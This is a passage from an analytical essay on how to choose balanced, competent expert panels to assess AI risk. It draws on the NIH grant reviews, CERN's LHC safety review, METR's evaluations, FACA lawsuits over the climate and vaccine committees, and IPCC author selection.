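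Knowledge and bias can also come from the same source. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, some of whom worked on subjects close to the applicant's. Li measured quality by the citations the research later received, which reviewers could not have known. If reviewers are better informed about work close to their own, their scores for it should rise more steeply with its later citations, and if they are biased towards it, they should favour it even when its quality is no higher.

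Li found both effects, and the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Replacing these reviewers with more impartial ones could therefore have led to worse funding decisions. The reviewers' bias was a preference for their own subject, and an employee's loyalty to a company could be much stronger. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since work in a fashionable field may be cited often even if it is poor.

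A simple model shows when an insider's extra knowledge is worth the bias. Suppose a panel has to estimate the percentage chance that a safeguard will fail. Insiders, who work for AI companies, guess 5 points too low on average, and their estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points. Outsiders are right on average, but their standard deviation is 12. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, so smaller is better:

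mean squared error = bias² + standard deviation²

A single insider has an error of 25 + 36 = 61 and a single outsider has an error of 0 + 144 = 144, so an official who can consult only one person should choose the insider.

A panel that averages its members' estimates cancels out much of their random error, but not a bias they all share. For a panel of *n* people, the formula becomes:

mean squared error = (average bias)² + (sum of the members' squared standard deviations) / *n*²

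A panel of ten outsiders has an error of 144/10 = 14.4. A panel of ten insiders has an error of 25 + 36/10 = 28.6, about twice as much. Outsiders do better than insiders on panels of five or more.

The best panel of ten has two insiders. Its average bias is −1, and its error is 1 + (2 × 36 + 8 × 144)/100 = 13.24. This is only slightly better than the error of 14.4 for a panel with no insiders, so a government could exclude insiders and lose very little accuracy.

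The result changes if outsiders are biased too. Suppose they all tend to guess 3 points too high, perhaps because many of them began studying the risk because it worried them.

| Insiders on a panel of ten | Error if outsiders are unbiased | Error if outsiders guess 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.40 | 23.40 |
| 2 | 13.24 | 14.20 |
| 5 | 15.25 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 28.60 | 28.60 |

The best panel now has five insiders, whose bias partly cancels the outsiders', and excluding insiders more than doubles the error. An appointing body that wants to ban them therefore has to check whether the remaining candidates lean the other way. In Field's survey, the AI safety researchers were far more worried than other academics. A panel made up of these researchers could be less accurate than a mixed one if they are too worried, but adding company employees would make it less accurate if they are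 right.

The numbers in the model are invented, and real appointing bodies don't know their candidates' biases. The model also assumes that members' errors are independent. Outsiders who have all read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more outsiders helps less.

The other assumption is that all members have equal weight, which is doubtful when insiders know details that nobody else can check. If the two insiders on the best panel together had half the influence, the error would be 15.25, and the panel would do better without them. A chair can reduce this danger by collecting everyone's estimates before the insiders speak.

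### When every expert has a stake

For some questions, everyone who knows enough to serve on a panel may have a stake in the answer. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, critics feared that the particle accelerator could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The management of CERN, the European physics laboratory that owns the collider, commissioned a safety review from five physicists. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), concluded that the collider presented no conceivable danger.

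The legal scholar Eric Johnson says in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that all five members of the review group came from CERN's Theory Division. A later version of the review lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, only under a Moscow institute. Johnson notes in an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), that this version dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation. CERN had called the group that wrote a 2003 safety report independent, but it never said so of these five.

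CERN could have chosen people from outside its staff, but it would have struggled to find particle physicists with no stake in the collider. CERN says that half of the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson argues that the other half are largely their friends and acquaintances.

The safety argument had also changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that CERN's collider might, under certain assumptions. According to the 2003 report, any such black hole would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that claim questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, which reached the same reassuring conclusion with a different argument. Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign of research aimed at a fixed result. In 2010 John Ellis,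 one of the five reviewers, called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

Ellis's reason was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's for billions of years. Ellis and colleagues calculated that these collisions already amounted to about 100,000 collider programmes. They acknowledged a gap in this argument. Most black holes made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped those. But a fast one without a charge could pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. They therefore pointed to very dense stars, which would have stopped even the uncharged ones and still exist.

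Outsiders could check most of this reasoning. An astronomer with no stake in the collider can judge whether the dense stars are old enough and whether cosmic rays hit them often enough. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga challenged the argument, and two physicists who had worked on it, one of them a member of the review group, answered some of his points but not all. A panel with an outside chair and a few astronomers could have made them answer the rest. It would still have needed particle physicists, but it would not have had to let them judge their own argument. The collider has since done no harm, so the review's conclusion looks right, but the way CERN chose the reviewers gave the public little reason to trust it.

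AI panels have a harder problem, because outsiders often can't see the evidence. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers of the published version therefore have to take METR's word for much of the case.

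If an appointing body counted access to a company's data as an industry tie, it would have to exclude the METR staff who had seen Anthropic's private evidence. There is some reason to count it, since evaluators who annoy a company may lose their access. But after seeing that evidence, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. It objected, among other things, that the company had relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence Anthropic shared, including an internal review, some monitoring results and a version of the report with five passages that the public could not see.

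A panel can at least ask for a statement of how much the hidden evidence matters. METR published one with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four AI companies, saying that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can mostly judge the reasoning in that report for themselves, but not the reasoning in METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic. A better solution is to let a few panel members without company ties read the full evidence in confidence and then report whether it supports the conclusion.

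### Giving insiders a role without a vote

Appointing bodies can use insiders' knowledge without giving them a say in the conclusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances cause cancer, appoints some people with conflicts as "invited specialists". They can share what they know with the working group, but they can't draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. This role suits a company engineer who knows how an AI model was trained. The engineer can correct factual mistakes, while the panel members decide how dangerous the model is.

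According to GAO, the FDA instead allows its committees to include one non-voting member who represents industry and is exempt from the conflict rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove these members wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust. The committees will probably lose little knowledge, because the company whose product is under review can still present its case and answer questions. Industry representatives are also there to speak for an interest, which they should do in a forum rather than on an expert panel.

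However, people denied a vote can still influence a panel. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affected their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, among whom those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA screens its members but not these speakers, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown one to a meeting. An AI panel that wants to hear from company staff should therefore pick the witnesses itself, pay for their travel and require them to declare their interests.

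Experts with industry ties can sometimes be full members if the question is narrow enough. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel includes engineers from industry, who know whether a substitute chemical will work in a refrigerator or a fire extinguisher. A separate scientific panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, so the engineers can help decide how to replace a chemical without deciding how much harm it does.

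Governments could divide questions about AI in the same way. Company engineers could sit on a panel that judges whether a safeguard is practical and what it would cost, while people without company ties judge how likely a loss of control is. The engineers would still have a reason to exaggerate the cost. In the ozone case, a company that sold a substitute and one that sold the old chemical had opposite interests, so each could expose the other's exaggerations. But AI companies may all prefer to avoid an expensive safeguard, so the panel would also need independent engineers who had tried to build one.

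## What makes a panel balanced

People use "balanced" to mean four different things, and an appointing body can achieve any of them without the others. A panel that mixes company engineers with independent ones, for example, is balanced in one sense.

### Four kinds of balance

A panel has a balance of disciplines if its members have the kinds of knowledge needed to answer its question, such as machine learning, computer security and law. It has a balance of viewpoints if members' opinions on the question are spread as the appointing body intended. It lacks a balance of interests if most members would profit from the same conclusion. A balance of regions and sexes is partly a matter of fairness, but it can also add knowledge, since someone who has worked in a country with few hospitals may notice harms that others miss.

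Suppose a government appoints twelve people to judge whether AI agents could escape human control. Six are women, and the members come from ten countries. Four work on machine learning, three on computer security, three on economics and two on law. Two consult for AI companies, two have grants from charities that campaign about AI risk, and eight have no ties to either. The panel is balanced in demographics, expertise and interests. But if all twelve have written that a loss of control is a remote possibility, it has no balance of viewpoints. An official who checked only CVs, passports and declarations of interests would not notice this, and nobody on the panel is likely to argue that the risk deserves concern.

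A panel can rarely have all four kinds of balance in full. Four disciplines, three viewpoints, five regions and two sexes make 120 combinations, twice the number of seats on the EU's Scientific Panel. An appointing body can match the totals for each category but can't fill every combination, so it has to decide which kind of balance to give up first. For a panel that estimates a risk, disciplines and viewpoints probably matter most, because they affect which arguments the panel hears. Regions matter more when the question is who will suffer the harm.

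### How many seats each viewpoint should get

An appointing body that wants a balance of viewpoints can aim for equal seats for each side, seats in proportion to the reference population (the whole group of qualified experts whose views the panel should reflect), or at least one seat for every serious position. Suppose 80% of a profession think a risk is small, 17% think it is large, and 3% think that nobody can estimate it. A panel of twelve would look like this:

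| Target | Risk is small | Risk is large | Nobody can estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional seats | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One seat each, the rest proportional | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Giving each side equal seats spares officials from having to know how many experts hold each view. But they still have to decide what the sides are, and this can settle the result. Suppose there are three sides, one of which thinks the risk is large. If officials split that side into people who fear terrorists and people who fear accidents, its share of the seats rises from a third to half.

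If each view gets seats in proportion to the number of experts who hold it, the panel's vote will roughly match a vote of the whole profession. But a survey could measure the profession's opinion more cheaply, and proportional seating leaves out small groups. A group that makes up 3% of the profession might have an objection that the other 97% have never had to answer.

Guaranteeing a seat for each serious position puts every serious argument in front of the panel without giving a small group much voting power. This seems the best of the three targets for a panel weighing evidence, because an argument needs only one competent person to make it. It is less suitable when votes are close, since the guaranteed seats could decide the outcome. Officials also have to say which positions are serious, and people object to both strict and generous answers.

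### False balance and capture

The objection to including a fringe view on a panel is that a seat gives it credibility it hasn't earned. If one of two experts on a platform says that vaccines cause autism, the audience may conclude that doctors are divided. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the near-unanimous questions from the divided ones than those who saw only the numbers.

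People judging a panel's report may make the same mistake. But Koehler's readers saw one comment from each side, whereas a panel can give a view one seat in twelve and explain in its report why the other eleven members rejected it. A bigger worry is that a member with a fringe view can use up the panel's time. Officials could therefore seat such a member only if some qualified opponents think the view deserves an answer.

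The objection to a strict answer is that the majority usually decides who is qualified. A panel made up only of experienced homeopaths would agree nearly unanimously that homeopathy works, and it could dismiss every critic as someone who had never practised. Majorities in respectable fields have been wrong too. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had trouble persuading them that a bacterium was usually responsible. They won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

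Stories like Marshall and Warren's are a poor guide to how often outsiders are right, because people forget the many outsiders who were wrong. But they show why a majority shouldn't be the only judge of its critics' competence. An appointing body can ask people from neighbouring fields to judge it, since they know the methods but their careers don't depend on the answer. Statisticians, for example, can tell whether a trial of homeopathy was sound without having practised homeopathy. Such reviewers would have judged Marshall and Warren competent, because they were trained doctors with laboratory results that others could check.

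### Whose views an AI panel should mirror

With AI, experts disagree about which group's majority view should count. Field's survey sampled mostly machine-learning academics. A panel of twelve that mirrored the whole sample would have about five members who think catastrophic risks are overstated, while a panel that mirrored only the safety researchers would have at most one.

Machine-learning researchers are a good candidate for the reference population because they understand how the systems work, and few entered the field because of a view about catastrophe. But Field's survey suggests that many of them don't know the research on catastrophic risk. Someone can be excellent at building image-recognition systems and have no informed opinion on whether AI agents will deceive their supervisors.

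AI safety researchers know the research on AI risk much better than outsiders do. But people who think the danger is imaginary seldom make a career of studying it, so agreement among safety researchers partly reflects who joined the field. The same is true of homeopaths, though the comparison is unfair in one respect, because safety researchers run experiments on AI models that sceptics can repeat, and the results sometimes contradict what the researchers expected.

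A wider group would add economists, security specialists, lawyers, risk analysts and people who study the harms of existing AI systems. Their views don't fit on one scale from relaxed to worried. Some think discrimination or fraud deserves more of the panel's attention than a loss of control does, and they could think so whether or not they expect a loss of control. The proportions in a wider group would also depend entirely on how many people from each field the official decided to count.

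Strictly proportional seats are hard to defend for an AI panel because none of these populations is clearly the right one. If a government announced "five sceptics and seven worried members, as in the profession", the dispute would shift to who counts as part of the profession. The government would do better to guarantee seats to the main positions, divide the rest fairly evenly, and publish its reasons. It could also use a different population for each kind of question.

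### What a random draw can and can't do

A government that avoids these choices by picking names at random from a list of qualified people may still get an unbalanced panel. The camps would get their fair share over many draws, but a government usually appoints only one panel.

Take a large pool in which 60% belong to one camp and 40% to the other, and draw twelve people. The chance of getting exactly *k* members of the smaller camp is

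C(12, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(12−*k*)

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from twelve. For *k* = 6 this gives about 18%, so nearly one panel in five is tied. Adding up the results for seven to twelve gives about 16%. In roughly one draw out of six, the smaller camp therefore has a majority on the panel. The larger camp gets its majority only about two-thirds of the time. A bigger panel reduces the problem without removing it. With 40 members, the smaller camp still gets a majority about 7% of the time.

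Officials can avoid this by drawing seven people from the larger camp and five from the smaller one. But someone then has to assign every candidate to a camp. Some of Field's respondents called the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about them, so it isn't obvious which camp they belong to. Members who know they fill a "sceptic" seat may also feel obliged to remain sceptical, which would make the panel more like a forum.

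Poor labels undo much of the benefit. Suppose an official puts each candidate in the right camp 80% of the time. One in seven people labelled as the larger camp would belong to the smaller one, and about a quarter of those labelled as the smaller camp would belong to the larger. If the official then draws seven people labelled as the larger camp and five labelled as the smaller, the smaller camp still gets a majority about 8% of the time, half as often as with no labels. An official could ask candidates directly, but a candidate who wanted a seat might claim whichever opinion fewer candidates held. A prior public position is harder to fake, though relying on one favours people who publish their opinions.

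### Why like-minded members add little

The usual argument for having many members comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In its simple form, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that members vote for the answer they think is correct, that each has the same chance, *p*, of being right, that *p* is more than a half, and that their votes are independent, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (keeping to odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

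Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 members is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 41 about 90% of the time. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 41 is right only about 10% of the time. On a question where a whole profession may share a mistaken assumption, a larger panel could therefore be wrong more often than a smaller one. Nobody can check whether panel members are right more than half the time about AI catastrophes.

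Independence is also doubtful, because experts often learn from the same papers and teachers. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far they are wrong in the same direction at the same time. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Suppose *n* members each estimate a quantity, with the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their average is

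(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

An average of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

A panel of 40, the size of the UN's, is equivalent to about eight independent experts if the correlation between members, ρ, is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3. This equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is. At a correlation of 0.3, increasing a panel from 12 members to 40 adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent expert.

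Adding members from a second camp helps much more than adding members from the first. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 within each camp and zero between them. Five members from each camp are then worth 4.5 independent experts in total, which is more than 40 members from one camp would be worth. Real camps share some of their evidence, so the gain would be smaller. The formula also does not account for bias and assumes that everyone is equally skilled. If the second camp's estimates are much worse, adding its members could make the average less accurate.

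An appointing body could estimate ρ by asking candidates seed questions and checking which of them miss the same ones. This would give it some idea of whether a panel's 40 opinions come from many sources or a few.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated solvers searching for the highest value on a ring of up to 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the position 2 ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then did the same with 5 and 11, and stopped when none of the three steps led to a higher value. Hong and Page measured each solver's ability by the average value it reached from all the starting points.

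Hong and Page then let teams of ten work in relay, with each solver starting where the last had stopped. Ten solvers picked at random beat the ten best by about two points out of 100. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also gave a theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group will almost surely outperform a group of the best individuals if the pool is large enough.

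The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The theorem can be repaired by assuming that no two positions have the same value, but she argued that the repaired version is trivial. It assumes that some solver can find an improvement from every position except the highest, so a group that contains every kind of solver must reach the top. The "best" group consists of copies of one solver, which all get stuck in the same place. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which often helps a search, and doubted that diversity had anything to do with it.

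In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer replied to the last point by choosing teams for their diversity instead of at random. These teams also beat the best solvers. But Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the problem. When nearby positions have similar values, so that skill on one problem carries over to another, teams of the best solvers can do better than diverse ones. Thompson is right that the theorem proves very little about people. Still, the simulation shows that a team can gain from a member who does worse alone but gets stuck in different places from the others.

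The model is also hard to apply to a panel because it assumes that every solver recognises a better answer on reaching it, and experts who disagree deeply do not. It fits a panel looking for ways to break a safeguard, because a member who finds one can demonstrate it to the others. It gives much less support to choosing diverse members to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, since no member can show the others that 5% is a better answer than 20%. The case for diversity in such estimates depends on how correlated the members' errors are.

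### What US law requires

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires balance on most groups of outsiders that federal agencies set up to get advice. Each committee must have a "fairly balanced" membership, which depends both on the members' points of view and on the work the committee has to do. Agencies must also ensure that the appointing authority doesn't inappropriately influence the advice. Meetings and records must generally be open to the public.

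The Act sets no target for the number of seats and doesn't define the reference population, and its regulations leave this to the agency. Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaigning groups, explain in their *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025) that an agency must write a plan identifying the points of view a committee needs and then look for people likely to hold them. The Energy Department's manual also calls for a table of members' attributes, such as where they live, and lists regions, minority groups and women's organisations among the factors to consider. That table could show a varied membership even if all the members agreed with each other.

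Judges have disagreed about the Act's balance requirement. In 1989, three federal appeals judges heard a challenge to a food-safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought the Act gave courts no standard to apply, and the third sided with the groups that had sued. Since 2025, three disputes over panels that critics called one-sided have tested the Act.

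### The Climate Working Group

In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, arranged for five people to review the science of climate change. According to the complaint, Wright knew from the start whom to appoint and called the members himself. Friedman, in the New York Times, lists the physicist Steven Koonin, the atmospheric scientist John Christy, the climatologist Judith Curry, the meteorologist Roy Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick. The mix of disciplines was reasonable for five seats, but all five members had questioned the scientific consensus that climate change poses severe risks.

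The Climate Working Group gave Wright its report in May. The Energy Department published it on 29 July 2025, the day the EPA proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for much of US climate regulation. The group concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive policies against it could do more harm than good. The EPA cited the report 22 times in its proposal. More than 85 scientists published a 459-page rebuttal.

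Wright's foreword said that the report was meant to "provide clarity and balance". This meant balancing the existing literature, with the group as a counterweight to bodies such as the IPCC. Asking critics to attack a consensus can be useful, provided that its defenders can reply before anyone acts on the result. But the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that the White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, so the government had removed much of what the group was supposed to balance. The Act also calls for balance among a committee's own members. A panel of five sceptics would not meet any of the three targets, since equal seats would give sceptics two or three places, and proportional seats one at most.

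The report also stated that no government official had editorial control over it. This may be true, but a secretary who has picked five people with known views has little need to edit their report. Emails that the government later had to release show that officials also set the task with the repeal in mind. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) reports that one political appointee told the members to cover the science "relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". A member hoped that the report would supply enough "reasonable scientific doubt", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy*.

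The two campaigning groups sued on 12 August 2025, alleging secrecy and a lack of balance. In September the government told the court that it had disbanded the group, and argued that this made the case moot. It also claimed an exemption for groups "assembled to exchange facts or information with a Federal official". Judge William Young rejected that claim in *Order* (2025) because Wright had assembled a defined group that wrote a report with policy advice. Young wrote that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". But he refused to order the immediate release of the group's records, since the plaintiffs could later challenge the EPA's final decision.

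The government then gave up its defence of the Energy Department. Its lawyer said at a hearing in December, "We are not contesting the merits" of the case (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). Young ordered the department to hand over the records, which showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

On 30 January 2026 Young entered a judgment that the group had been an advisory committee under the Act and that the violations were "established as a matter of law". The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the release of the documents enough to make up for the secrecy, and dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had broken the Act. Young did not order the department to withdraw the report or take it offline, and the department said it was pleased that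 the judge had refused to bar it from using the report. The case did not settle what a balanced group would have looked like, because the government never defended the group's membership.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later without using the report. Its final rule relied on legal arguments, and the agency said in a footnote that it would not rely on the group's work because of concerns raised by commenters (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, suggests that the scientific opposition and the ruling made the report too risky to use in court. If so, the Act helped keep an unbalanced report out of the official reasons for the decision, but it didn't change the decision.

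### The vaccine committee

A judge did address what balance requires for the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members and began to appoint replacements. He argued that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. This is the capture objection, that like-minded experts had taken control of the committee.

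The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over Kennedy's vaccine policies in July 2025, and later added a challenge to the new members. The government replied that the new committee was fairly balanced. Judge Brian Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that it probably was not. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), Murphy found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, three had tangential experience, and at least six had none.

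IFLScience's *RFK Jr.'s Child Vaccine Policy Changes and Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked* quotes Judge Murphy's reasoning that a committee of non-experts can't embody balanced views "within the relevant scientific community". Murphy measured balance against that community, which the Act doesn't specify, rather than counting supporters and critics of vaccines. On this reading, a view counts towards balance only if the person who holds it is qualified, so an official can't balance a committee of experts by adding amateurs who disagree with them. The reading still leaves open who decides which community is relevant. Identifying the community was fairly easy for vaccines, but it would be much harder for a judge who had to choose between machine-learning researchers and safety researchers.

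If Kennedy was right that the old committee leaned too far towards approval, the remedy was to appoint qualified people with doubts about particular vaccines, or specialists in drug safety with no ties to manufacturers. The capture objection justifies looking beyond a community's own nominees, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement of competence.

Murphy's order went much further than Young's. It blocked 13 of the new members from serving and suspended the committee's votes since the takeover, including votes to weaken its recommendations for hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines. It also blocked a separate CDC decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations. The government appealed only the block on the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said Murphy hadn't explained why the law allowed the court to block the members (Raymond,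 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The government said the committee had too few members to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines, and that a court might block any new appointees too. The plaintiffs' lawyer called the block "important protection for America's public health". Both sides may be right, because removing unqualified members stops bad advice, but the country also needs good advice, and a court can't easily appoint people to give it.

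### The FDA's expert panels

An agency can avoid the dispute over balance if the Act doesn't apply to its panel. In 2025 the FDA began holding public discussions, which it called "expert panels", on subjects such as talc, hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. The agency chose the speakers and says the panels fall outside the Act. The regulations exempt meetings at which officials seek advice from each person individually, and the FDA's panels take no vote.

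The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the FDA's July 2025 panel on antidepressants in pregnancy "alarmingly unbalanced", complaining that only one of the ten panellists had stressed the drugs' importance. Earlier that month, most speakers on the menopause panel favoured wider use of hormone treatment, and in November the FDA announced that it would remove most of the strongest warnings from those products. Many specialists considered the warnings outdated, and the speakers may well have been right about them, but an audience that heard a dozen hand-picked experts could not tell how many of their colleagues disagreed.

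The FDA has a better claim to an exemption than the Energy Department had. The Climate Working Group wrote a joint report, which Young relied on to show that the group had given advice. Separate remarks at a public meeting are easier to describe as individual opinions, but they can have much the same influence as a committee's advice if an official picks ten people who will each recommend the same thing. The Act's test depends on the form in which people give advice, so an official who wants a one-sided panel has a reason not to let it vote or write anything together.

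## Who chooses the members

The energy secretary who set up the Climate Working Group and the officials behind the FDA's expert panels picked every member themselves. Stricter criteria might not have changed the result, because many different panels could satisfy a rule that calls for "outstanding expertise" or a "fair balance", and whoever makes the appointments chooses among them.

The IPCC's latest selection shows how much freedom such criteria leave. Its Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, and Working Group III assesses ways to limit it. In 2025 both chose authors for the seventh assessment under the same written criteria and over the same few months. The table shows the share of each kind of nominee that each group selected, calculated from figures in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) and *Report by Working Group III* (2025).

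| Nominees | Chosen by Working Group I | Chosen by Working Group III |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 20% |
| Men | 16% | 17% |
| New to the IPCC | 14% | 20% |
| Experienced in the IPCC | 43% | 17% |
| From developing or transition countries | 18% | 19% |
| From developed countries | 20% | 18% |

In Working Group I, nominees with IPCC experience were three times as likely as newcomers to be selected. In Working Group III, newcomers were slightly more likely to be selected. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the nominees or from how each group defined a newcomer. But both results comply with the criteria, which specify only "a mixture" of people with and without IPCC experience.

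### Governments nominate and scientists select: the IPCC

The IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018) set out the duties of the three main kinds of contributor to a chapter. Coordinating lead authors organise the chapter and make sure it is finished to a high standard. Lead authors write it. Review editors, who can't be authors of the same chapter, check that the authors have properly considered outside reviewers' comments. Lead authors may also recruit contributing authors, who supply text or data on particular points and don't go through the formal selection.

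Each government has a focal point, often its environment ministry or weather service, which receives applications from experts and sends the IPCC the names it supports. Observer organisations, such as universities with the right to attend IPCC sessions, can also nominate people. The Bureau of each working group then chooses from the nominees, and can add people whom nobody nominated but whose publications its members know. Bureau members are mostly scientists, but governments elect them.

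For the seventh assessment, nominations closed on 17 April 2025. Working Group I's staff spent about a week sorting 1,019 nominees by expertise. Each Bureau member then had about three weeks to identify 15 candidates per chapter, and later cut most of those lists to nine. The working group's co-chairs proposed a team for each chapter, and the Bureau revised the teams by email before settling them at a two-day meeting in Geneva. Working Group III's Bureau members ranked the nominees independently before discussing them, so nobody could follow a colleague's choices.

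The criteria are a range of views and expertise, a spread of regions, a mix of returning and new authors, and a balance of men and women. Views are an official criterion here, unlike at the UN and EU panels. But the working groups' reports give figures only for region, sex and experience, so outsiders can't tell from them how wide a range of views the Bureaus achieved.

The IPCC (2025) appointed 664 of 3,771 nominees, about 18%, across its three working groups. Of those appointed, 51% came from developing countries or countries in transition, up from 44% in the sixth assessment, and 46% were women, up from 33%.

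The share of authors from the global south depends on whether one counts citizenship or workplace. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half of the assessment's authors were citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% worked there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 were citizens of other countries. A Kenyan scientist in London may know a great deal about Kenya, but probably has the same colleagues, funders and journals as a British scientist there. Adam Standring, in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Participation* (2022), reports that researchers have described relying on such scientists for regional representation as "gaming the system". He adds that low and lower-middle income countries supplied only 14% of the sixth assessment's authors.

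A few institutions supply many of the authors. Tandon counts 13 from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, 11 from Imperial College London and 10 from the University of Cape Town. The Bureau can only partly correct an uneven list of nominees. Working Group I chose 31% of its South American nominees and 18% of its European ones. But Europeans got 65 places and South Americans 19, because Europe had six times as many nominees.

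The main weakness of the IPCC's method is that governments can filter the candidates before any scientist sees them. Standring says some focal points pass on every application while others select among them first, and that some may ask whether an expert is likely to agree with government policy. A government can also decline to nominate anyone. In 2025 the US State Department cancelled its nomination process, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Ten American universities with observer status and the American Geophysical Union organised nominations instead, and the IPCC appointed 46 Americans. A second route for nominations is therefore very important, but scientists in countries without such well-connected universities may not have one.

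Governments may also send people whose employers have a stake in the result. Tandon found 13 authors at Saudi institutions, only five of them Saudi citizens. Five of the 13 worked at a petroleum research centre and one at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The IPCC (2024) explicitly allows experts from industry on its author teams. Thirteen people out of 664 can't control an assessment, but they could have some influence over a single chapter.

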